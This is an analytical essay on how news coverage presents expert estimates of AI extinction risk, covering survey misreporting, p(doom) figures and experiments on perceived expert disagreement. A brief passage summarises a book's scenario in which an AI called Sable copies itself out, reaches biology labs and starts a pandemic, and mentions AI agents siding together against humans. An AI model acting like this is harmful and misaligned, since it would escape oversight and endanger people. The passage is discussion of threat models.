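Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem of making AI safe to keeping space probes, nuclear reactors and computer networks safe. They also argue that AI training resembles evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but left them craving ice cream. Kraus replied that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He thought existing AI systems might help researchers make later ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus considered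 this possible but unproven.

On the second, Kraus pointed out that intelligence isn't the same as power. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus argued that better security or closer monitoring could have made each step harder. Sable might also face billions of other capable AI agents, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another against humans.

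On the third point, Kraus objected that the book assumes society will move towards superintelligence without reacting to the danger. Kraus argued that job losses, scams or attacks involving AI could alarm people enough to make governments act. Safety methods could also improve gradually as each generation of AI helps with the next. The authors doubt this, because a method that works on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that can. Kraus thought they hadn't shown why the change would be so sudden.

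Kraus called Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent premature, and thought it too early for sceptics to declare victory. His review gives no survey median and no estimate of his own. But its readers can see why an informed person might be far from certain of extinction and still worry about it, which is hard to learn from two opposed quotations.

### Comparing the two ends

The table shows how each extreme appeared in these stories, if at all. The examples support only half of the expectation that pessimists would offer numbers and sceptics would offer insults.

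| Coverage | Near-certain view | Near-zero view | Figures in between | Researchers' survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, March 2023 | In words | None | None | None |
| Taylor, June 2023 | None | In words | None | None |
| Munk Debate, June 2023 | None | In words | Tegmark, above 10% | None in von Wendt's summary |
| Stories about Yampolskiy, 2024 | As a number | LeCun, in TechRadar | Musk, 10 to 20% | 5%, in Business Insider |
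| Kaste, 2025 | In words | Unnamed critics, with no clear estimate | Liu, around 50% | None |
| Kraus, December 2025 | In words and as 99.5% | None | None | None |

Near-certain forecasts appear both in words and as percentages. Yudkowsky and Soares used words when they had room to argue for their forecast. Percentages tend to appear when someone else summarizes a pessimist's view in a sentence or headline. A search for percentages would find the 2024 coverage of Yampolskiy but miss Yudkowsky's TIME essay, which is probably the best-known near-certain forecast of the period.

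Near-zero views are expressed in words rather than numbers much more consistently than near-certain ones, and many of the dismissals are about the people who are worried. LeCun said that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". Mitchell told Griffiths that it is "great marketing" to say your product could destroy humanity. The phrase "useful idiots" is another example. Any of these explanations could be correct without settling how large the risk is, because people can believe something true for bad reasons. A story that sets one of them against a 99.9 percent estimate is comparing an explanation of why people worry with an estimate of the risk.

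Turning such remarks into numbers doesn't help much. Lists of estimates often give LeCun's as below 0.01 percent, with a note that he considers AI doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. But the chance of extinction by asteroid is far smaller than that. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* cites an estimate of about 1 in 1,000,000 over the next century, while Tegmark put it at 1 in 100,000,000 during the debate. (The two agree if Tegmark's figure is for a single year.)

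How extreme LeCun seems depends greatly on which number is used for his estimate. In log-odds, the 99.9 percent in the headlines about Yampolskiy is 9.9 away from the survey median of 5 percent. LeCun is less extreme than that if his estimate is 0.01 percent, which is 6.3 away, but more extreme if it is 1 in 1,000,000 (10.9 away) or 1 in 100,000,000 (15.5 away). Yampolskiy's figure also varies from story to story, so although both men are far from the typical researcher, it is unclear which of them is further.

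### What editors can say in their defence

Story formats differ in how much disagreement they require. A debate needs people who will defend each side of a motion, so a researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent, with wide uncertainty, would not fit well on either team. A profile needs only its subject and often limits the other side to a paragraph about unnamed critics, as Kaste's report does. In a book review, the reviewer provides the opposing view, and an opinion essay doesn't need one.

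Editors have good reason to print extreme views. A story about Soares has to report that he expects everyone to die, because that belief is why he is in the news. Softening it to match the median estimate would misrepresent him. The press would also be doing its job badly if it ignored arguments because few experts accepted them, especially when nobody can check the majority's estimate either. Fridman gave a similar reason for interviewing Yampolskiy on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said he was excited about the future, but that people shouldn't build it "with blinders on".

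This defence works best for pieces that contain an argument, such as the TIME essay or Kraus's review, because readers could judge the reasoning for themselves. It is much weaker for a short news item about a 99.9 percent estimate. The summary at the top of Business Insider's story gives two reasons for Yampolskiy's figure, that no AI model so far has been safe and that future ones are unlikely to be free of bugs. Most researchers would probably accept something close to both, yet the median estimate among researchers is 5 percent. The summary leaves out the step from bugs to extinction, which is where he differs from them.

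The defence also does not justify leaving out what other experts think. One commenter in the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued that outliers should be careful about acting on their own views, but that it is much less worrying for them to advise governments, which will also hear from experts closer to the median. Newspaper readers may not hear from those other experts. An editor can give Soares or LeCun as much space as the story needs and still add a sentence on how many researchers agree with him.

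## Stories in which a middle figure led

Some of the most repeated figures about AI and extinction are far from 0 or 99 percent. In 2023 campaigners and columnists told readers that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. In January 2024 many headlines gave the chance as 5 percent, and at the end of that year news stories reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's estimate of "more than 10 percent" helped start an online panic.

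These cases are evidence against the claim that the press mainly prints extreme estimates, though only a count of stories could refute it. A middle figure can lead the news, but stories that led with one were often no more moderate than those about Yampolskiy.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The 10 percent figure reached a large audience on 24 March 2023 through a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the two founders of the Center for Humane Technology. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent. They wrote that half of the over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" questioned in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or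 similarly severe disempowerment.

Stuff (2023), a South African technology site, repeated the statistic and the comparison with engineers in April. Max Tegmark used the statistic in TIME. Tristan Harris, one of the essay's authors, cited it on NBC, on his podcast and three times in a video called *The AI Dilemma*, according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's critical Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

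The statistic comes from one question in a survey that AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 149 answered a question about extinction from AI advances in general, and their median estimate was 5 percent. Another 162 answered a question about extinction caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median estimate was 10 percent, and 81 of them gave 10 percent or more.

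Each retelling dropped part of the question. The New York Times essay left out loss of control, and Harris's website left out disempowerment. Tegmark left out both and reported only that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction.

Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and said both publications should correct it. She thought it was a stretch to present 81 people as half of all AI researchers. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 invitations and calculated a response rate of 4 percent for the question.

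That calculation is misleading because, as AI Impacts later explained, only a random subset of respondents saw each version of the question. Most of the people not counted among the 162 never had a chance to answer it. The relevant response rate is 17 percent. Of the 162 people who answered, 50 percent gave an estimate of 10 percent or more, give or take about 8 points. The greater uncertainty is whether the people who answered the survey resemble those who ignored it.

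The critics had a better case against the choice of figure. Of the two medians available, the campaigners quoted the one that was twice as high. Harari and colleagues also misdescribed the respondents, who had written papers for academic conferences and may have had no connection to the leading companies.

Even so, "half" was close. A third question asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, and 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the much larger 2023 survey, the equivalent share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question. Saying "at least a third" would have been more careful and nearly as effective.

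The comparison with a plane leaves out the other half of the engineers. On that third question, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Sundin showed how easily someone could use the same answers to reassure people. Of the 559 who answered, 110 gave at least a 50 percent chance to an extremely good outcome, while 50 gave that much to an extremely bad one. He jokingly suggested the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" He also objected that the plane didn't exist yet, and that asking researchers about the dangers of superhuman AI was like asking the Wright brothers about jumbo jets.

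Despite its faults, the line gave readers a rough idea of how many experts were worried, which a quotation from Yampolskiy can't do. People with much more extreme views also found it useful. If Anyone Builds It, the website for the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, introduces its collection of expert opinions with the 48 percent figure. The figure supports the website's statement that concern is widespread among researchers, but not the book's title, because a researcher who answered 10 percent thinks humanity will probably survive.

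### The 5 percent headlines of January 2024

In the press release for its next survey, AI Impacts gave both the median answer, 5 percent, and the mean, 16 percent. It compared the mean to Russian roulette, in which one bullet in six chambers gives a 16.7 percent chance. Most journalists did not use the mean, although it was the more frightening number and came with a vivid comparison. Scientific American reported that the headlines in early January all gave some version of the 5 percent figure.

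News outlets described the same 5 percent figure very differently. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* called it a "small chance", while the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) called it "non-trivial". IT Brew began with "Phew", since experts had "only" said 5 percent, then asked Katja Grace whether that was good or bad news, and she said it was "totally bad news".

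Many outlets also misreported the result. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* attributed the figure to the wrong question. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) omitted "at least" when describing the answers, and IFLScience confused the median with the mean. The news site Decrypt interpreted the survey as showing that only about 5 percent of researchers saw a high chance of extinction.

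| Outlet | What it reported | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | A 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity | 5% for AI advances in general, 10% for loss of control |
| The Independent | 48% of participants gave a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad | 48% of the optimists gave at least 5% |
| FOX 9 | Almost 58% said there was a 5% chance | About 58% gave at least 5% |
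| IFLScience | A mean of 5% | A median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% |
| Decrypt | About 5% of researchers saw a high chance | Half of researchers gave 5% or more |

Decrypt's mistake changes the story most. If 5 researchers in 100 were sure of extinction and the other 95 ruled it out, the median answer would be zero. The actual median was 5 percent, so concern isn't confined to a small group. AI Impacts had warned against this confusion after its previous survey, in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, and noted that nearly half of those respondents had given 10 percent or more.

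The error in FOX 9's headline is subtler. About 58 percent of researchers put the risk at 5 percent or more, but the headline applies "at least" to the danger itself, as though researchers had agreed on a minimum. About 42 percent had given less than 5 percent. The Washington Examiner's "5% or greater risk" has the same problem, although its article attributes the estimate to a majority.

Headlines like Gizmodo's make experts seem to agree more than they do, while a story that sets Yampolskiy against LeCun makes them seem to agree less. "Researchers say there's a 5% chance" sounds like a joint finding, although even the middle half of the answers ran from about 1 to 20 percent. Of these outlets, only IFLScience let readers see that many researchers were well above the headline figure. It reported that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance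 above 10 percent. (It should have written "at 10 percent or above", since no question had a median higher than 10.)

### Famous people with moderate numbers

Other middle figures came from individuals. In December 2023 the New York Times ran a column by Kevin Roose about p(doom), which it called Silicon Valley's "morbid new statistic". Valuetainment's summary of the column described how an inside joke among AI researchers had become part of everyday conversation. Shendruk later objected to the word "statistic" because nobody had measured or calculated anything.

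A year later, Hinton's estimate was itself the news. *AI 'godfather' shortens odds on tech wiping out humanity within decades* (Milmo, 2024) reported in the Guardian that Hinton now saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within thirty years. His earlier figure had been 10 percent, the bottom of the new range, so it's unclear how much his opinion had changed. In August 2026 he still gave CNN a figure of 10 to 20 percent. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as telling the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate.

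Hinton is moderately more worried than the typical researcher. The low end of his range is twice the survey's median, and the high end is near its 75th percentile. The actual difference is larger, because his estimate covered only the next thirty years, while the survey's general question had no time limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his best-known estimate in September 2025, when he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase could include outcomes that most people would survive. Journalists usually give his range as 10 to 25 percent, so a story that printed only the 25 would make him sound more pessimistic than one that printed the range.

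Some outlets used a middle figure to represent the extreme position. Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (November 2024) presented two experts with "opposing opinions" and introduced Daniel Kokotajlo as the "so-called AI Doomer". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 20 percent, the same as the top of Hinton's range, and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70 percent. Earlier that year, Windows Central had quoted only his estimate for catastrophe. The same person can therefore appear in the middle or high band, depending on which outcome an outlet asks about or reports.

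*Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) opened with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, then gave five experts' yes-or-no answers to the question in its title. Three said no and two said yes. This format can't record an answer such as "probably not, but there's a 5 percent chance", so it reduces a range of opinion to a vote.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon's argument was more specific than that phrase.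 Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake, and he thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied the next day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

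According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, the thread's views had grown from 110 million to 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024. Amodei joined in, saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic than Hinton's, though the two sound similar. If the risk stayed at Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent in each decade, the chance of extinction within thirty years would be 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), above the top of Hinton's range for the same period. Anyone coding news stories would probably put ">10%" in the middle band, but a person who believed the risk was 60 percent could write the same thing.

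Journalists and bloggers then changed the estimate in both directions. Axios wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would also fit one in a billion. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, gave no number and summarised the warning as AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". Shendruk changed the next decade to "by 2030", and paddo changed it to "this decade", both of which shorten ten years to a little over four. If the risk were spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years would be about 4 percent by the end of 2030, so the earlier deadline makes Hubinger's estimate sound more than twice as high as it was.

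Many people took the number as a warning. Axios compared it to the head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Harari and colleagues had also used a plane to explain a 10 percent risk three years earlier, and both comparisons work because nobody would board. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. The Information used the label "doomsayer", which would have suited Yampolskiy, in the headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

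Axios suggested that researchers and the public were interpreting the number differently. Inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear a safety official reporting a fault. The distinction has some merit, but the two readings are compatible. If an inspector gives a lift cable a 10 percent chance of failing because he has no idea whether it will hold, people still have a good reason to avoid the lift.

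Hinton had been giving a similar estimate for years, so the size of the number doesn't explain the panic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril" and drawn only about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg argues that the later reaction was larger because Americans had since turned against the AI industry, largely over data centres. In one recent poll, 64 percent said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

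He also offered a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible just because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, but Lichtenberg points out that it can make people seem to agree far more than they do. Hubinger's post was easy to misread in this way because it combined a belief he attributed to "we" with his own estimate. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's account, one calling it "broadly accurate", and a hurried reader could easily have assumed that they all gave the same 10 percent estimate.

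Other writers dismissed the number. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that it substituted an expert's reputation for data. Harford, an economist and columnist, asked why people who found the question too complicated shouldn't "just make up a number". He said people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention, and he doubted that exchanging p(doom) estimates was a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

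Harford mentioned one set of forecasts that people can partly check. A project involving Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, has AI systems predict a range of disasters, including small ones that will either happen or not within a few years. The systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger put the chance of a far worse outcome at more than twice that 2050 figure, in less than half the time. The forecasts are hardly decisive, since accuracy on small accidents may be weak evidence of accuracy on extinction, and Harford himself introduced them with "for what it's worth".

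Harford and Shendruk are right that Hubinger's estimate isn't based on an accepted method, but neither is LeCun's, so this objection can't show that Hubinger is too pessimistic. Hubinger's post was also newsworthy whether or not his number was accurate, because the person in charge of making Anthropic's future systems safe was saying publicly that he thought the work might well fail.

But readers couldn't learn from his post, or from Hinton's and Amodei's interviews, how many researchers share each man's view. Citing several famous people together helps only a little. Axios's explainer on the episode gave the views of five, from Yampolskiy to LeCun, and a reader might assume each spoke for about a fifth of the field. The explainer also included a chart of experts' estimates, the highest of which was 21.5 percent, for dangerous AI capabilities. Readers could easily mistake those estimates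 for p(doom), but they were for catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, which is a different and broader outcome.

Shendruk wanted her readers to stop trusting such numbers, and she did more than most to show how they vary. Her chart of forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament gave separate medians for AI experts, superforecasters and the public. But the table above it, headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", listed five people, including two with estimates over 80 percent and nobody who dismisses the risk.

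## Experiments and polls: how readers judge expert disagreement

Readers may get the wrong idea of how far experts disagree, whether a story leads with an estimate of 99 percent or 10 percent. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI extinction risk, but psychologists have studied how people judge disagreement among film critics, economists and climate scientists. Their experiments give some support to the complaint about pairing extreme estimates, but the clearest effects are modest and appear mainly where most experts agree.

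### Two comments beside a full count

The most useful test is in Derek Koehler's 2016 paper, *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, examined whether two opposed comments would affect people who could also see exactly how many experts were on each side. This was a demanding test because these people had all the information they needed to put the comments in proportion.

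His first three experiments were about films. American participants, recruited online, saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. They then estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided over the other five. One group saw only the counts. Another also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

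| Experiment | People analysed (all groups) | Average estimate for good films, counts only | Average estimate for good films, counts and two opposed excerpts | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 184 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 0.29 |
| 1b | 275 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 0.35 |
| 1c | 281 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 0.59 |

The excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the good films from the ones that divided critics. The effect size in the last column is the difference between the two groups' average performance, in standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means that a person who saw only the counts would do better than a person who also read the excerpts about 58 percent of the time. For an effect of 0.59, the figure is 66 percent, and if the excerpts made no difference, it would be 50 percent.

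The effects are small, and the one in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance. The largest came from the experiment in which Koehler made people rate each excerpt, so that they had to read it. He suggests the effect could be stronger in ordinary news, where a quotation may attract more attention than a background statistic. That seems likely, but he didn't test it.

In the same experiment, he asked participants how much the critics had agreed. The average rating was 3.63 among people who saw only the counts and 2.53 among those who also read the two opposed excerpts, a large gap of about one standard deviation. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the rated statements were about "the reviews" and some participants may have been thinking of the two they had just read.

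Another group read two typical excerpts instead of two extreme ones, and its average was 4.48. These mild comments therefore made the critics seem more united than the counts alone did. A story quoting two researchers who both put the risk of extinction at 5 percent might likewise hide from readers how much the field disagrees.

Koehler's last experiment was closer to news about policy. Each of its 393 participants saw one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The panel was split on the other two. On one of these, 38 percent agreed and 36 percent disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers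 to find jobs. Some participants also read one comment from each side.

The pair of comments clearly lowered the agreement people perceived when the economists largely agreed, but made little difference when the economists were split. People who read comments on the near-unanimous statements were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

So two opposed comments can make experts seem more divided even when readers see the full count. But Koehler measured perceived agreement in three ways, and the most concrete measure, how many of 20 further economists readers expected to agree with the statement, showed no statistically significant effect by itself. Readers may sense more disagreement without greatly changing their estimate of how many experts are on each side.

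Koehler didn't set out to explain the effect, but he suggests several possible reasons. Seeing one expert on each side may lead people to divide the field into two camps and give them closer to equal weight. Conflict between experts may also make people less certain about the whole subject. Or people may fail to allow for how the journalist chose the speakers. Koehler cites a 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They thought worse of prison guards in general, even though they knew he had been picked because he was unusually cruel. This suggests that readers may misjudge expert opinion even when an article mentions that Yampolskiy is an outlier.

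Earlier experiments on news articles gave mixed results, as Koehler acknowledges. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues found that balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism made experts seem more divided. Corbett and Durfee found that adding a dissenting expert's comment to an article had no reliable effect. In Jensen and Hurley's experiment, reading pairs of conflicting articles made the science seem less certain on one issue and more certain on another.

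### Telling readers where most experts stand

Two quotations can mislead readers, and one possible remedy is to add a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence on how many experts hold each view. Imundo and Rapp (2022), psychologists at Northwestern University, tested this in three experiments on climate change. People who read a contrarian argument thought there was less agreement among climate scientists, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it. Whether the contrarian was an expert made no difference.

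People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the mainstream view than before. Northwestern University (2022) presents the study as evidence that false balance leads audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. Imundo and Rapp focused more on the weight-of-evidence statement, which they called a promising way for journalists to include fringe views without making a settled question look controversial.

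This result and Koehler's finding that comments had an effect even beside an exact count can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who saw the count and the comments with people who saw only the count. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could prevent the damage done by contrarian arguments. A statement could undo that damage and still leave readers with a less accurate picture than if they had never seen the arguments.

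The form of the statement probably matters too. Imundo and Rapp's participants read a sentence stressing how many experts agree, while Koehler's had to interpret a table of figures. The order is a less likely explanation, since Koehler showed some people the table before the comments and others after, and this did not reliably change how much agreement they perceived. He also cites work by Dixon and colleagues in which figures on expert agreement did more to offset false balance when they appeared beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

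A weight-of-evidence statement about climate is easy to write because it needs only one number. An equivalent statement about AI has to describe a spread of estimates, and readers could misunderstand it in more ways.

### What people imagine behind a range

The simplest way to report a spread of estimates is to give its two ends. For AI Impacts' general question, a journalist could accurately write that nine in ten researchers put the risk of extinction between 0 and 70 percent. But readers would still have to guess how the answers are distributed within that range.

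Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people interpret the numerical ranges that often accompany forecasts. They found that people varied substantially in the distribution they pictured behind the same kind of range. It made little difference whether the range was for a probability or for an outcome, such as an amount.

Suppose three readers see the range of 0 to 70 percent. One imagines the answers spread evenly, another imagines most of them in the middle, and the third imagines two clusters at the ends. The third reader has the bimodal picture that critics of the coverage fear, without having read any extreme quotations. All three pictures are symmetrical, so each puts the median at 35 percent, seven times the real median of 5 percent. Only a reader who guessed that most answers are near the bottom of the range would get close to the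 real median.

Being good with numbers doesn't seem to solve this. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate people made more accurate estimates overall from such ranges but were also more likely to assume that values were spread roughly evenly. That assumption would be badly wrong for the survey of AI researchers.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two further studies in which people's motivations also influenced how they thought the values in an ambiguous range were distributed. A reader who distrusts AI companies could assume that most estimates in a range of 0 to 70 percent are high, while an enthusiast could assume that most are low.

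These studies tested ranges for a forecast, whereas a survey range shows how far forecasters differ, so readers may interpret the two differently. Still, the studies are a good reason to report the median and the middle half of the answers as well as the lowest and highest, since each extra number rules out some wrong ideas about how the answers are distributed.

The evidence suggests that journalists can report uncertainty without losing readers' trust. According to the University of Cambridge's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (2020), a series of experiments, including one on the BBC News website, found that numerical ranges helped people understand how uncertain a statistic was, and that people continued to trust the figures and their sources.

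### Experts who conflict and experts who are unsure

If one expert puts a risk at 0 percent and another puts it at 20, a reader gets about as much information as when both put it somewhere between 0 and 20. Several teams have tested whether people respond the same way when experts contradict each other as when they agree that they don't know.

Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) reported three studies in which people generally preferred sources who agreed on a vague message to equally believable sources who contradicted each other, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. This suggests that a story pairing Yampolskiy with LeCun might make AI researchers look divided and also lower readers' opinion of them.

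But when the outcome was bad, Smithson's participants were almost evenly split between preferring conflict and preferring vagueness. Extinction is an extremely bad outcome, so readers of these stories may not strongly prefer experts who agree on a wide range.

In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (2012), Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine gambles in which they might lose €1,000. For each gamble, the researchers worked out the certain loss that a student considered equally bad. A larger certain loss means that the student found the gamble more frightening.

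| What the two experts told the student | Average certain loss considered equally bad |
|---|---|
| One said the risk was 0%, the other said 20% | €102 |
| Both said 10% | €146 |
| Both said it was somewhere between 0% and 20% | €221 |

The students found the risk least frightening when the experts contradicted each other. Baillon and colleagues think this is because one expert was certain that there was no danger, and the students gave that expert extra weight. When instead one expert put the chance of loss at 80 percent and the other was certain of it, the pattern reversed, and the students found the conflict worse than the vague agreement.

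A second experiment, with 63 students in Rotterdam, produced a similar difference at the low end. But when the students had to state the probability of loss directly, they gave almost no extra weight to certainty. When one expert said 80 percent and another said 100, the students' average answer was 91 percent, barely above the midpoint of 90. Confident experts may therefore affect people's choices more than they affect people's probability estimates, though the samples were small and nobody stood to lose real money.

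If the first result holds for news, a flat dismissal by LeCun would reassure readers more than a vague estimate from a cautious colleague, and Yampolskiy's near-certainty would alarm them more. No participant in these experiments heard from two experts who were certain of opposite things, so it is hard to say how readers would react to both men in one story, though the two effects might cancel out.

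How people react to conflicting estimates also depends on what they compare them with. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports experiments in which people chose between a small certain sum of money and a larger uncertain one. When one source put the chance of winning at 25 percent and another put it at 75, people treated it just like a range of 25 to 75 percent. But when they chose directly between the conflicting sources and the range, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting sources.

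Newspaper readers usually see only one version of a story, so they might treat 0 and 99 percent as a range covering nearly every possible answer and conclude that experts have no idea. This would be a different mistake from thinking that the field has split into two confident camps, and a survey of readers would need to distinguish the two.

Even experts who give moderate estimates can seem to be in conflict. *Conflict and Ambiguity* (Smithson), a study of 395 adults, found that people saw conflict between two ranges when one lay entirely inside the other and both had the same midpoint. Jan Leike's estimate of 10 to 90 percent might therefore seem to clash with a colleague's estimate of 40 to 60 percent, although the two might differ mainly in how certain they are.

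### Splitting the difference between 99 and 0

A reader who knows only Yampolskiy's 99 percent and LeCun's zero might settle halfway between them, at 49.5 percent, which is about ten times the survey median of 5 percent. No experiment has shown that readers of AI stories do this.

Readers who see two conflicting expert estimates might settle near the midpoint. In Baillon and colleagues' second experiment, students gave probabilities close to the midpoint between two experts' estimates. In trial runs of a related task, many people chose the midpoint simply because it was easy. But the experts in the second experiment were only 20 percentage points apart. If the gap were 99 points, readers might instead side with whichever expert seems more credible, or ignore both.

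Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was about 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. These results don't suggest that most people choose a figure midway between near-certain and near-zero. Many respondents had probably never read a story that paired the two men, however, so the survey doesn't show how such a story would affect their estimates.

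The answer of 50 percent also depends on averaging the percentages directly. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 9 percent if LeCun's estimate is taken as 0.01 percent, and 1 percent if it is taken as one in a million. The same two quotations could therefore support very different compromises, though hardly any reader would do this calculation.

Readers can also misjudge what experts believe without misjudging the risk. Someone who assumes that each man speaks for half the field would think that 50 percent of researchers consider extinction nearly certain. Judging by AI Impacts' survey, that assumption would overstate the size of the near-certain group at least tenfold, and that of the near-zero group probably by less. The same reader could still decide that LeCun is right and put the risk itself far below 50 percent.

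### What researchers have asked about AI

The largest experiments on news about AI catastrophe measured only people's own concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms to society or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of doom distracts people from problems such as bias.

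Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in every case. This is good evidence that people don't just ignore alarming headlines. It doesn't show whether the headlines changed anyone's idea of how far experts disagree, because Hoes and Gilardi weren't studying that. A vivid headline could make someone more worried without changing their view of whether experts are divided, united or uninformed.

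Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested how news about AI affected trust in a nationally representative sample of 1,491 Americans. Their experiment did not test expert disagreement, but it shows that such studies are practical, and a similar sample could read two versions of a story about p(doom).

The Harvard event described earlier comes closest to showing what happens when people hear both sides on AI extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a talk followed by a moderated conversation in which the speakers raised points for and against alarm. The median estimate among attendees rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. The few experts present seem to have lowered theirs.

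If people always settled halfway between two sides, a median of 50 percent should have stayed about the same. But the event had no comparison group, and the newcomers were probably few. Its organisers didn't ask attendees what they thought most experts believed, so the results can't show whether the conversation made the field seem more divided.

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 on how people perceive expert disagreement about AI, and no poll asking the public what AI experts believe about extinction. Several surveys come close. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 Americans dozens of questions in October 2025, but none about what experts think or whether they agree. Pew Research Center (2025) compared the views of the public and AI experts, and O'Donovan and colleagues compared those of researchers and the British public,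 but both surveys asked each group only about its own views.

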